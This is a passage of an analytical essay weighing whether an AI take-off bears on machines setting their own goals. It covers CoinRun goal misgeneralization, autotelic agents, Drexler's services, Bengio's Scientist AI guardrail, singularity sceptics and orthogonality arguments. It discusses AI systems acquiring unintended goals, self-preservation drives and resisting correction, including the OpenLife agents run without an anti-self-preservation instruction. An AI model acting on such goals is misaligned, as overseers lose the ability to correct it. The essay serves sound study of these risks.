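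The problem in CoinRun was easy to fix. When just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agent went after the coin far more reliably. Shah and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* and found that if the coin's position varied within the last 20% of the level during training, the agent could cope with coins anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a method for learning the right goal without any reward information from the changed levels, although the agent continued to learn in them.

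But these researchers knew what to vary, because they had planted the misleading pattern themselves. A company that trains an AI on years of office work won't know which of the many regularities in that work corresponds to the coin always being on the right. The toy experiments don't show how often a large system will learn to follow the wrong one, or whether the result would be dangerous. Langosco and colleagues name two prerequisites for the failure: training varied enough to teach robust skills, and a stand-in goal that matches the real one during training but diverges from it later. They expect most real problems to meet both conditions. The failure doesn't require a take-off, since it has already occurred in a small network that played a cartoon game and had no part in designing its successor.

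### Machines built to choose their own goals

Nobody wanted the CoinRun agent to have a goal of its own, but other researchers deliberately build systems that generate goals, because they hope to copy the way children learn. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) survey this work in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*. They call an agent *autotelic*, from the Greek for "self" and "end", if it represents, generates, pursues and masters its own goals.

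"Goal" has a technical meaning here. It is a pair, g = (z, R), in which z is a compact description of what to achieve, such as the coordinates where a block should end up, and R is a function that scores progress towards it. Usually an engineer supplies both. An autotelic agent takes over at least the choice of which goal to pursue next, and it runs in a loop:

1. It observes its surroundings and picks a goal.
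2. It acts, and records what happens.
3. It scores the attempt itself and adjusts its behavior. Failed attempts can also be useful. If the block landed in the wrong place, the agent can treat that place as if it had been the target and learn how to get a block there.
4. It updates its way of picking goals, and starts again.

Picking goals at random would waste a lot of time, since some are trivial and others are impossible. One popular remedy is to favor the goals on which the agent's performance is changing fastest. A formula from the survey gives each group of goals the value

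v = (1 − success rate) × learning progress

where learning progress is the size of the recent change in performance, up or down. Suppose that an agent can stack two blocks 95% of the time, and that this rate has moved by one percentage point lately. It can stack three blocks 40% of the time, up 20 points. It has never managed to lift a block that somebody glued to the table. With these made-up numbers, the values are 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005 for two blocks, 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 for three, and 1 × 0 = 0 for the glued block. The agent practices with three blocks. As it gets good at this, the value falls and something harder takes its place. If it later forgets how to stack two blocks, its performance there changes again and it goes back to them. Teodorescu and Yuan (2022), in *Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents*, describe the same movement from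 easier to harder goals, which can continue until the agent has mastered every skill within its reach.

If "setting its own goals" means choosing tasks within a broad mandate, these systems do it. The idea of rewarding an agent for progress towards goals it has set itself dates from 2007, and trying it did not require a take-off.

These agents usually choose from a narrow range of goals, though. Colas and colleagues point out that in most of this work, engineers define the space of possible goals in advance, and that even agents that learn the space for themselves can mostly pick only goals within the range of what they have already encountered. An exception is an algorithm called IMAGINE, which recombines the language of earlier goals to describe new ones. But even there, the designers decided that acquiring skills is worthwhile, and the algorithm doesn't evaluate that decision. Autotelic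 agents are therefore poor evidence that machines will revise their final goals, however inventive the agents become in setting other goals.

The word "own" is also somewhat loose, because whether a machine sets its own goals can depend on what we count as part of the machine. Agent57, an earlier reinforcement learning algorithm, automatically picks a setting at the start of each training episode that balances the reward for exploring against the reward for the task. Its creators don't describe this setting as a goal. Colas and colleagues observe that if you count the picking mechanism as part of the agent, the same program is autotelic, meaning that it sets its own goals.

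### A take-off made of services

So machines can acquire or generate goals without a take-off. The other half of the view, that a take-off could happen without machines having final goals, owes most to Eric Drexler. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) objects that studies of superintelligence usually assume something that plays the role of a mind in a rational agent, and that the rational agent is an abstraction that began as an idealized model of human decision makers. He prefers to start from the research and development that produces AI systems and the tasks those systems perform.

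His slides for a workshop that January, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), summarize the core of the argument. Research and development consists of tasks, and AI can automate tasks. Automating AI research leads to recursive improvement of the technology, and that leads to "comprehensive AI services", a collection of systems that can automate human tasks in general, including developing new services. The collection as a whole has the generality that other writers expect of a single mind.

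The battery laboratory could be run this way, with one service that searches the literature, another that proposes materials, a third that simulates them, and a fourth that trains better versions of all four. The loop could get faster every year without any system in it wanting better batteries. The people who order the batteries may be the only ones who want them. This satisfies the premise that AI improves itself, provided that "itself" refers to the technology and not to an individual machine.

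Drexler allows that people will build agents. In a talk at EA Global (2018), a conference of the effective altruism movement, he described them as useful products of the technology, but said that a technology base "is not inherently in itself an agent". He presented services as the short path to superintelligence rather than as a slow and cautious alternative.

One worry is that a collection of services could amount to an agent even if no single service is one. Carlsmith gives a toy example in which a firm automates its chief executive. One system predicts how a plan would affect long-term earnings, another generates plans that score well on this prediction, a third predicts whether a panel of human judges would find a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth breaks the chosen plan into jobs for other systems. Together the systems plan strategically to make the company rich, even though none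 of them is trying to do that on its own.

That is a real but limited concession from Drexler's side. The combination has an objective, and people chose it. Dividing the work also allows humans to keep some of the jobs, including checking the plans. Carlsmith questions how long they would keep them, because humans would hold the work back more as the machines speed up. He also thinks that modules interacting in complicated ways might start behaving like an agent even though nobody designed them to, possibly with an objective that nobody chose.

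### The Scientist AI

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a "Scientist AI" that would be highly intelligent but have no goals in the world. They break agency down into intelligence, goal-directedness and *affordances*, which are the actions open to a system. A system can have some of these without the others. A person with locked-in syndrome, for example, may be brilliant but unable to act.

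Scientist AI has a world model, which generates theories that might explain the data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. A battery researcher could ask how likely a new electrolyte is to catch fire, and get a probability and the reasoning behind it. Bengio and colleagues argue that such predictions are enough to design good experiments, so science wouldn't need a machine whose goal is to make discoveries.

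Even a system that only makes forecasts can affect the world. If people believe its prediction about an election, the prediction may change the result, and the system could come to favor self-fulfilling forecasts. The proposed remedy is to ask for predictions about an imagined world in which the Scientist AI doesn't exist or has no influence. Training would also use a fixed objective that doesn't depend on the real-world effects of the system's answers, so that it never gets practice at influencing events. The objective's single best solution is the correct probabilities, and more computing power should bring the system closer to them. The authors expect this to make the system safer as it grows, but the guarantee holds only in the limit of unlimited computing power, and the design is still a research plan.

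Its creators foresee three uses. It could speed up human science. It could act as a guardrail by estimating the harm an agent's proposed action might do and blocking the action if the risk is too high. It could also help people build smarter AI, including superintelligence, so the plan allows for a take-off in which the leading system has no goals.

As Bengio and colleagues acknowledge, somebody could quite easily turn an AI that only answers questions into an agent by asking it how to achieve some goal, following its answer, feeding the results back in, and asking again. Whoever runs this loop supplies the goal, so the machine still hasn't set one for itself. But the loop produces a superhumanly capable agent, and the only thing that had prevented this was that nobody had run it.

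### Does intelligence bring drives with it?

The psychologist Steven Pinker and the AI researcher Yann LeCun are well known for a simpler reason to expect machines without ambitions. They argue that intelligence does not by itself produce drives, because being able to work out how to get something is different from wanting it. Bales and colleagues cite Pinker's essay *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* for a related point, that people create AI systems and therefore control what form they take.

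Bostrom should readily accept the claim about drives in its narrow form, since it fits his orthogonality thesis. The claim is a good reply to the idea that a machine will become ambitious once it is clever enough.

This view is a much weaker reply to the power-seeking argument, which relies on instrumental convergence rather than an innate desire for power. An AI can also acquire goals in ways unrelated to its intelligence. Bengio and colleagues mention that an AI trained to imitate people could learn their instinct for self-preservation. They add that some people might build in that instinct deliberately, because they want a more human companion or would welcome a world in which AI replaces humans.

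The related point about control has the same weakness. People decided every detail of CoinRun, including the reward, but the agent they trained still didn't learn the goal they wanted.

### Whether people will settle for tools

Even if everything Drexler and Bengio propose worked, people might still build agents because agents are more useful. The independent writer Gwern Branwen makes this case bluntly in a 2018 passage that Carlsmith quotes. He writes that "autonomous agent AIs are what we and the free market" want, and that everything else is a substitute. In his view, people who use Google Maps want to reach their destination without driving, not to get good advice about the route. Branwen allows that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but he thinks there will always be pressure to adopt them.

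Carlsmith's own reasons are more guarded. He thinks planning is a powerful way to get results in a complicated and unfamiliar environment, and that even a system that only answers questions might answer better if it planned which data to gather and which lines of reasoning to follow. He cites an earlier essay by Branwen for the related point that learning itself involves such decisions. Agents may also be cheaper to make, because training one general planner and adapting it to many jobs might cost less than building a separate tool for each. Similarly, if the only cheap wood is flammable, firms will sell flammable tables even to customers who would have paid the same for fireproof ones.

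Against this, he warns that people have a poor record of predicting what AI will need. We often wrongly assume that a machine must have the same abilities humans use for a task. The self-driving cars on the road when he wrote, for example, had little of the broad understanding of their surroundings that one might have expected them to need. If planning systems turn out not to be uniquely useful, he says, that would be a substantial source of comfort.

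By early 2025, the industry was behaving much as Branwen had predicted. Bengio and colleagues describe the leading AI companies as increasingly focused on generalist agents, which would plan and act across almost all tasks that humans can perform. They argue that competition between companies, and between countries, selects for more autonomous systems.

This is decent evidence about what companies expect to sell, but weaker evidence against Drexler. A take-off depends on what works for AI research, and a company could sell agents to the public while using a collection of narrower services in its own laboratory. A commercial agent also normally gets its goal from the customer, who wants a flight or a working piece of software. The demand for agents still matters indirectly, because companies have to train planning systems on long, varied tasks to meet it, and stand-in goals can develop during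 such training whether or not a take-off comes.

Bengio and colleagues compare the situation to a game in which each player has reason to take a risk that is terrible for the group, and they think global coordination is the only solution. They hope a Scientist AI would make an agreement easier to reach, since countries could give up the most dangerous agents and still get many of the benefits they wanted from those agents.

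## The view that no take-off is near, or that the idea is unsound

If no take-off is coming, it can't be used to predict when other things will happen, such as machines setting their own goals. Sceptics doubt the take-off for very different reasons, and one well-known sceptic still expected superhuman machines. Some argue that AI can't keep improving fast enough for an intelligence explosion. Others argue that machines unable to set their own goals could never drive one. This second argument reverses the usual one by making goal-setting a condition for the singularity rather than a result of it.

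### Walsh's six arguments

Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, predicted that AI would reach superhuman intelligence in 30 or 40 years, but gave six reasons to doubt runaway exponential growth. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, answered all six, although he had published nearly the same points in 2015.

| Argument | Walsh | Yampolskiy's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-thinking dog | Speed isn't intelligence. A dog that thought faster still wouldn't play chess. | Nobody has tried it. An old processor can't transcribe live speech, but a faster one can. |
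| Human level | Human intelligence is one point on a wide spectrum, with no special claim to be the tipping point. | A human with unlimited time and memory could compute whatever a computer can, so the human level may be special after all. |
| Meta-intelligence | Being good at a task differs from being able to improve how good you are at it. | A machine better than people at everything would also be better at AI research. |
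| Diminishing returns | The easy gains come first, and endless improvements can add up to a finite total. | Some shrinking gains add up without limit, and a better system may make bigger discoveries. |
| Limits of intelligence | Physical laws, and perhaps laws of complex systems, constrain any thinking machine. | The limits may be too far away to matter. |
| Computational complexity | No amount of growth makes an undecidable problem decidable. | A superintelligence doesn't have to solve those problems, and plenty of others remain. |

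The arguments from limits and complexity show that intelligence has a limit, but not how high it is. Walsh says there is no reason to suppose that humans are close to that limit, and equally little reason to suppose that it is far above us. Growth that stopped at a thousand times human ability would still count as an intelligence explosion. The argument that a dog with a faster brain would still think like a dog is a good answer to anyone who expects faster chips alone to cause an explosion, but Chalmers and Good were relying on better designs.

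Yampolskiy's mathematics on diminishing returns is correct but gives little support for a take-off. Where Walsh imagines gains that halve each time, Yampolskiy offers the harmonic series, 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + …, whose sum has no upper limit. The sum grows so slowly, however, that if each term were one year's progress, the system would need more than 12,000 years to get ten times as far as it got in the first year. For a take-off, the rounds of improvement would also have to get shorter, fast enough to make up for the shrinking gains. Walsh adds that the problem may also get harder. He quotes the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen on a "complexity brake", the tendency of natural systems to require more and more specialized knowledge the better we understand them.

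Walsh and Yampolskiy both rate the meta-intelligence argument among the best objections to the singularity. Yampolskiy replies that a machine that beats people at everything beats them at AI research by definition. This doesn't quite answer Walsh, who asks whether being good at other things would help a machine become better than people at AI research.

Walsh's evidence is now dated, however. He observed that deep learning had produced much better speech recognition, but that this had done nothing to improve deep learning, which people still had to improve by hand. The coding agents of 2026, unlike speech recognizers, can write code, and machine learning algorithms are code. *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) describes agents such as Claude Code and Codex as planning, using tools and carrying out long multi-step tasks. Doing a task is still different from improving the machine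 that does it, since an agent might program an experiment perfectly and be unable to tell which experiments are worth running. But the gap is much narrower when the task is programming.

If Walsh is right, people may end up with superhuman machines after having to "program much of this painfully ourselves". People would still be directing the research, so the second premise of the argument about goals would fail. Machines could still acquire unintended goals, as the CoinRun agent did in training that people ran.

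### Thorstad on growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad grants more than most sceptics do. He accepts for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level. He disputes the growth in intelligence that is supposed to follow. Advocates typically have in mind a machine hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than a person, and ordinary exponential growth takes a while to produce one. If intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years.

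Most models of an intelligence explosion use hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity at a definite date. In Bostrom's model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad compares this with a famous 1960 model of world population. Population had been growing at an accelerating rate, and under the model it would become infinite in 2026 if this continued. It is now 2026, and demographers expect the population to level off, which shows that a curve can fit past data very well and still predict very badly a few decades ahead.

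Thorstad thinks such a strong claim needs equally strong evidence, and he gives four further reasons to expect growth to slow down. One is that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where people catch the slow fish near the surface first. A billion dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. Replacing human researchers with AI doesn't remove the difficulty, because the easier ideas have already been found.

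He also expects bottlenecks. Suppose an experiment in the battery laboratory takes ten days, and on one of them everybody waits for a furnace. Infinitely fast thinking would cut the experiment to one day, but more intelligence couldn't shorten it further until someone built a better furnace. There are also physical constraints. Factories and power stations take time to build, and the transistors in the best chips are already only about ten times as wide as an atom.

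The remaining reason for doubt is that intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than computing power. Thorstad cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modeling, in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. If intelligence had kept pace with hardware, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022, which he expects many readers to find implausible.

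This argument is weaker than it looks, because "linear" depends on the scale. Chess players measure strength in Elo points, and every extra 400 points multiplies the ratio of a player's expected score to a given opponent's by ten. A program that gains Elo at a steady rate is therefore improving that ratio exponentially. Walsh made the same point against believers in the singularity, noting that exponential growth in intelligence becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but it is as much a problem for sceptics. Thorstad could reply that advocates need to produce a scale that measures something that matters and on which growth is explosive, and that seems fair.

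Thorstad's replies to the two best-known defenses of the singularity are more convincing. Chalmers supported proportional growth by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. Thorstad points out that this is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. The comparison also confuses intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer. Bostrom's model assumes that past hardware progress took roughly constant effort, but economists estimate that the effort rose about eighteenfold.

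Thorstad doesn't claim that any of this makes a singularity impossible. AI would have to keep accelerating through many rounds of self-improvement to prove him wrong. A year or two of startling progress wouldn't be enough, since he accepts that growth can be fast for a time. His position is reasonable but not much use as a warning, because the take-off would have happened by the time the evidence against him was complete.

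The singularity Thorstad argues against is also more extreme than the argument about goals requires. The battery laboratory with the slow furnace falls short of a singularity by his standard, yet it does ten years of experiments in one. At that speed, people could lose track of what their machines are doing. Thorstad allows that diminishing returns may not be a severe obstacle to research that goes only slightly beyond current knowledge.

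He does think doubting the singularity makes AI catastrophe harder to argue for. If power-seeking machines improve gradually, someone has to explain how they would overcome rivals that had time to react, and how hacking or money would let them end humanity. Someone also has to explain why people should act now, when later generations may understand the technology better. These are problems for Carlsmith, whose argument doesn't assume a take-off. They concern what a machine could achieve more than whether it would have a goal.

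### Whether intelligence is one quantity

Walsh assumes that we can measure and compare intelligence. Thorstad cites several people who deny this. If intelligence is a loose collection of abilities with no common unit, "a thousand times more intelligent" has no clear meaning, and neither does a graph of intelligence against time.

Chalmers suggests using programming ability instead, which avoids this difficulty but raises another. Thorstad wants advocates to name a kind of intelligence that both improves the design of AI and brings the enormous powers they expect a superintelligence to have. Programming ability obviously improves AI design, but it is much less obvious that a machine with superhuman programming skills would be superhuman at running an army or winning an election.

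This objection allows for a take-off in one ability but denies that it would imply a take-off in all the others, including whatever ability a machine would need to examine its own purposes. Evidence that very different abilities reliably improve together as AI systems advance, and keep doing so beyond the human level, would count heavily against the objection.

### No subgoals, no singularity

Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, argues that current machine learning cannot bring about a singularity because it lacks the abilities needed for recursive improvement, such as choosing subgoals. Erden thinks it unrealistic to expect these systems to "define relevant subgoals for themselves", because they learn from huge amounts of data or from long trial and error with rewards. There is hardly any data for a goal that nobody has reached.

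Another missing ability is learning without forgetting. When engineers train a neural network on one task and then on a second, the second round of training adjusts the same internal numbers the first task relied on, and often destroys what the network had learned. Engineers can mix old examples into the new training, but Erden considers this a workaround that takes more resources the longer the system runs. He also says that current systems can't quickly combine their existing skills into more advanced ones, an ability he regards as the essence of recursive improvement.

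Erden's claim about subgoals was too strong even for older systems. The autotelic agents that Colas and colleagues surveyed in 2020 chose which skills to practice next, though usually from a range that engineers had set. By 2026, a coding agent given a broken program will reproduce the fault, trace it, write a test and try a repair without anyone listing those steps. Erden could answer that the agent learned the steps from the millions of times people have fixed programs, but this would narrow his claim to saying that machine learning can't find useful subgoals where no such record exists. A counterexample would be a system that pursued an unfamiliar research goal for months, chose intermediate steps that worked and built later steps on earlier results.

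In Masumori and colleagues' experiment, machines came partway to setting their own goals. Six agents based on language models ran on the open internet for about twelve weeks, with no assigned task except, in effect, to keep going. Their posts drew little response, so they switched from posting in bulk to writing things only they could write, and from broadcasting to building relationships. That looks like choosing subgoals, and the agents had no fixed score to guide the choice.

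The agents also stored what they learned outside the underlying language model. Other processes recorded experiences as a network of linked statements and turned recurring lessons into written policies, which the agent read each time it started up. After about ten weeks, the main cluster of the first agent's memory had 2,690 connected items. Erden wouldn't count this as learning, because he thinks learning requires a lasting change in the system itself, and the model's weights didn't change. His point about forgetting in neural networks therefore stands.

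A take-off may not need networks that never forget. If each AI system builds the next, it can train the new one from scratch on all the old data plus some new data. This is expensive, but AI companies already train new models. Erden's objection applies best to the older picture of a single machine that keeps rewriting itself.

Erden is not really a sceptic about the singularity, because he thinks a new kind of AI he proposes could set one off in the near future. The AI would be modeled on evolutionary developmental biology, the study of how evolution reuses and rearranges the processes that build an organism, and would represent the world in separate, reusable parts. A better model of the world would improve the system's behavior, which would help it gather knowledge and improve the model further. Erden thinks people could choose how closely to control the singularity because they would be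 able to read the system's parts.

His argument can therefore easily support the opposite view. If a singularity requires machines that choose their own subgoals, and machines turn out to be able to do that already, one obstacle to it is gone.

### Only living things have goals

A group of biologists and philosophers makes a deeper objection, which better planning software wouldn't answer. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, argues as follows:

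1. General intelligence includes the ability to set and adjust one's own goals.
2. Only a system that makes and maintains itself has goals of its own.
3. Algorithms don't make themselves. People supply their objectives, their data and the computers they run on.
4. So today's kind of AI will never be generally intelligent, and superintelligence is a myth.

The second step rests on *autopoiesis*, or self-manufacture. A living cell makes proteins, which fold into working shapes only in the right internal chemistry. Some of those proteins help keep the chemistry right by moving substances through the membrane. Each part of the cell depends on others that it helps to produce. If this process stops, the cell dies, so things can go well or badly for it. Jaeger says that the cell's first goal is to stay alive and that nobody had to give it that goal. Goals in his sense don't require thought, so a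 bacterium that swims towards food has them.

Jaeger accepts that an algorithm can choose among tasks without human help, but not that this makes the goals its own. He says a language model "never will" set its own goals. A year later, he and four co-authors restated this position in *Naturalizing relevance realization* (Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues, 2024). They add that an organism must constantly work out which of countless features of its surroundings matter. They think no algorithm can fully capture this process, because nothing matters to a system that doesn't want anything.

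*A third transition in science?* (2023) concludes that organisms can't be equivalent to any computer, since mathematics based on set theory can't capture the new opportunities that living things find and use. On this view general AI is impossible, but its authors don't think anyone can prove their claim formally. A working general AI would be the obvious way to refute it.

Jaeger argues that an algorithm could overcome the limits he sees only by building its own hardware according to its own goals. This would require new materials and a kind of computing that doesn't separate software from hardware. He expects general AI, if it ever comes, to emerge from a biology laboratory.

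OpenLife's makers wanted its six agents to come closer to this standard. Every call to the language model used part of a fixed monthly budget, and an agent that ran out counted as dead. The researchers removed some of the underlying software's default instructions, including one against self-preservation. At first, the agents woke every five minutes, and the first of them spent most of its daily budget on waking at night and going back to sleep. After the researchers lengthened the interval, that agent named itself "sami" and rewrote its description of itself as a message to the next self that would wake. The project also reports its first outside income.

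The experiment wouldn't meet Jaeger's standard. The budget was a rule that people wrote, and unlike a dead cell, a "dead" agent can be restarted from a backup. People also created the agents' accounts, repaired failures and made changes that the agents asked for. The agents' talk of survival is weak evidence too, since they could find out that they were part of an artificial life experiment, and several took an interest in the research. Masumori and colleagues don't claim to have created life.

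The OpenLife experiment does count against some of Jaeger's claims about what algorithms can do. He wrote that they could affect the world only through people and couldn't deal with ill-defined problems. The OpenLife agents still needed a good deal of help, but they acted online without a person approving each step, and their problem, "find a way to keep going", was very ill-defined. Jaeger can call their behavior mimicry, but if any behavior, however successful, can be mimicry, his theory no longer predicts what machines will fail to do.

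An intelligence explosion would only require machines that are good enough at designing better machines. A perfect mimic of an AI researcher would be enough, even if nothing mattered to it, and so would Drexler's collection of services. Jaeger's argument can rule out a take-off only if AI research includes problems that a mimic would get wrong. Perhaps it does, since deciding what is worth investigating is a large part of research. Experiments, rather than facts about cells, can settle whether it does.

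The line between living and non-living things may also be less sharp than Jaeger and colleagues say. *A Matter of Time* (2026) warns that treating agency as a basic property of life risks "descriptive vitalism" unless someone explains how it could emerge gradually from simpler matter. The criticism is only partly fair to Jaeger, who does explain agency through self-manufacture. But if agency did emerge gradually, machines might have some of it too. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) agrees that organisms, unlike artificial systems, set their own agenda from the start, and looks to them for ideas about how to build machines.

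Even if Jaeger is right about goals, the worry about machines remains, because a machine can pursue something nobody asked for without having a goal of its own in his sense. The CoinRun agent's habit of running right came from outside, as Jaeger could point out, since people supplied the levels it trained on. But none of those people wanted it to ignore the coin.

### Acting as if it had already happened

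Even if the sceptics are right about the take-off, people could still act as though the sceptics were wrong. Hassani (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Monism*, a paper largely about how organizations should manage AI, worries less about the singularity than about the "premature assumption" of it. Institutions may treat AI as if it already had comprehensive, self-sufficient intelligence and hand it important decisions without proper scrutiny. For example, a bank might let a credit model decide on loans and stop employing anyone who could tell when the model was wrong.

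Hassani calls present systems bounded and brittle, citing a 2019 book by the AI critic Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis. A description that old is a poor guide to what systems can do in 2026. But the warning about overestimating AI doesn't depend on it, because an institution can overestimate a very capable system as easily as a weak one.

In Hassani's scenario, people voluntarily give up control to machines that may not be improving themselves at all, whereas in the argument about machine goals they lose control because AI improves too fast for them to follow. Hassani's scenario could go badly even if the bank's model had no goal of its own, because the model could keep maximizing whatever someone had told it to maximize years earlier, even after everyone who remembered the reason had left.

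## Whether a take-off date says anything about when machines set goals

The dispute over whether a take-off is coming matters for machine goals only if a take-off would make a difference to them. A little probability theory lets us say how much. Let T be the claim that a take-off begins by some year, say 2040, and let G be the claim that machines set their own goals by the same year. Then

P(G) = P(T) × P(G given T) + P(not T) × P(G given not T)

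The chance that machines will set their own goals is an average of the chance if there is a take-off and the chance if there isn't, weighted by how likely a take-off is.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that P(G given T) is 0.9 and that new evidence raises a forecaster's P(T) from 0.2 to 0.5. The effect on P(G) depends on how likely she thinks G is without a take-off.

| P(G given not T) | P(G) when P(T) is 0.2 | P(G) when P(T) is 0.5 | Rise |
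|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no goals without a take-off) | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.12 |
| 0.9 (a take-off makes no difference) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |

The rise in P(G) is always the rise in P(T) multiplied by the gap between the two conditional probabilities. If P(T) rises by 0.3, P(G) rises by 0.27 when the gap is 0.9 and by 0.12 when the gap is 0.4. Someone who thinks the gap is close to zero can ignore take-off forecasts when thinking about machine goals, however good the forecasts are.

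A large gap doesn't show that a take-off causes goal-setting. P(G given T) covers every case in which both have happened by 2040, including cases where machines set their own goals in 2030 and the take-off comes in 2038. A take-off forecast for 2038 gives the earliest date for goal-setting if machines can't set goals without a take-off, and the latest date if a take-off can't happen without machines that already set goals.

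The calculation also assumes that the conditional probabilities stay fixed while P(T) changes, and often they won't. Suppose a battery laboratory finds that its AI can run a whole research project alone. That is evidence for a take-off, but it also makes goal-setting more likely without one. If P(G given not T) goes from 0.5 to 0.8 while P(T) goes from 0.2 to 0.5, P(G) rises from 0.58 to 0.85. It would have reached 0.82 even if P(T) hadn't changed, so the higher chance of a take-off accounts for little of the rise.

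### The gap for each sense of goal-setting

None of the writers discussed so far states a gap between take-off and machines setting their own goals, but their positions imply one, and it depends heavily on what "setting a goal" means.

| Sense of goal-setting | Reason to expect a small gap | Reason to expect a large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing subgoals | Planning programs already do it, so both probabilities are close to 1. | Erden thinks current machine learning can't find useful subgoals and that a singularity requires this ability. |
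| Choosing tasks within a broad mandate | The autotelic agents that Colas and colleagues survey do it, within a range that engineers usually set. | People may be too slow to choose the tasks during a take-off, so machines would get much broader mandates. |
| Acquiring unintended final goals | Kokotajlo and Langosco and colleagues describe goals that form in ordinary training. | Chalmers's long chains of successors, and Soares's sharp left turn, give goals more chances to go wrong. |
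| Revising final goals | If Bostrom is right that systems guard their goals, both probabilities are low. | If Totschnig is right that understanding can change a goal, a take-off might supply the understanding. |

Jaeger would put both probabilities near zero in every row, because he doesn't think an algorithm's goals are ever its own.

For unintended goals, the answer also depends on which machines we count. If any machine counts, the agent that ran past the coin in CoinRun is already an example. But people usually worry about a machine that has an unintended goal and is also powerful enough to resist correction. A take-off makes such a machine much more likely because it supplies the power, even if the goal formed earlier.

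### Whether a superintelligence would reconsider its goals

For revising final goals, a lot depends on what kind of intelligence a take-off would produce. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that people who fear superintelligence rely on two kinds without noticing. They reconstruct the usual argument like this:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and humans would not control it.
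2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, meaning that it could end humanity.

Müller and Cannon say that the claim about losing control is about *general* intelligence, meaning the human kind but more of it. The orthogonality thesis is about *instrumental* intelligence, or skill at finding means to a given end. They think both premises are true when read this way, but that the conclusion doesn't follow because "intelligence" means something different in each.

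Müller and Cannon use the example of a chess computer. An ordinary one finds excellent moves but has no information about its power supply. To become a threat, it would have to reason beyond the game and recognize that people could turn it off, or that more electricity would help it win. They compare this to the difference between a foot soldier, who works out how to carry out an order, and a general, who may decide that a particular battle isn't worth winning. They question why a machine that can reason this broadly wouldn't also ask whether winning at chess is worth the trouble. They imagine a greatly improved Go program that can supposedly think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" but not "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". The line between these thoughts seems arbitrary to them.

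If they are right, P(G given T) is fairly high for revising final goals. But their main evidence is that humans, who are not superintelligent, reflect on their goals and sometimes change them. So the ability should arrive with human-level general intelligence, which is where a take-off starts but which could exist for years without one. On their view, a date for human-level AI would be a better guide to when machines can revise their goals than a date for a take-off.

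In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Häggström (2021) replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agrees that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its final goal and would act on whatever it decided. But he doesn't expect it to change that goal, because a machine whose final goal is to make paperclips, for example, would judge any new goal by how many paperclips it led to.

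Häggström also questions whether the machine fails to reach the "inaccessible" thoughts because it is too limited. A more intelligent machine is less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, since intelligence includes avoiding false beliefs. If "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go, a machine that cares only about Go can consider the thought that killing everyone has negative utility, but it will judge the thought false if the number of wins stays the same.

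One reply to Cannon's forum post about the paper, *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*, illustrates what this might be like from the inside. In its scenario, you learn that everyone you love is in a secret prison and that you are in a simulation full of unconscious characters. Your loved ones will go free if white wins a certain game of Go, but will be tortured forever if black wins. You would happily bribe the character playing black. If another character told you that some things matter more than Go, you would understand the remark and carry on playing.

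Another reader offered a counterexample, AIXI-tl, a mathematically defined superintelligence whose goal never changes, though it would take too much computing power to build. The example doesn't really work, because AIXI can't reason about its goals, so it can't show what a system with that ability would decide. Bales and colleagues reply more simply that many people in history, all with general intelligence, have threatened large parts of humanity without going through any transformative self-examination.

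Häggström allows some exceptions. Suppose a much stronger AI can read the paperclip machine's code. It promises 10¹⁷ paperclips if the machine rewrites its goal to preserve ecosystems, and threatens to smash the machine and destroy every paperclip it finds if the machine refuses. The machine rewrites its goal because that produces more paperclips. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) point out that their counterexamples depend on the machine's environment. The counterexamples refute only a strong version of the thesis, on which almost any intelligence and goal can go together in *every* environment. They don't refute a weaker version, on which almost every pairing is possible in some suitable environment. A world full of machines that can read each other's code is more likely after a take-off, so this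 is a reason, though an odd one, to expect a gap.

The other exception would be much bigger. Häggström admits that his reply partly assumes the point it defends, that stable final goals are possible. That assumption would be wrong if objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and learning them compels the agent to act on them. He is sceptical of this but doesn't rule it out. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* takes the possibility more seriously and puts the chance that the thesis is true near 50%. It argues that if moral realism is true, a vastly intelligent machine would see that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not. This is close to the Kantian possibility that Chalmers considered, and it would give machines more room to revise their final goals.

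Neither side has given a number for P(G given T). *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* observes that Bostrom's arguments support a claim about what is possible, but that people treat them as support for a claim about what is likely. Müller and Cannon show that a general intelligence could think about its goals, but not that it would change them.

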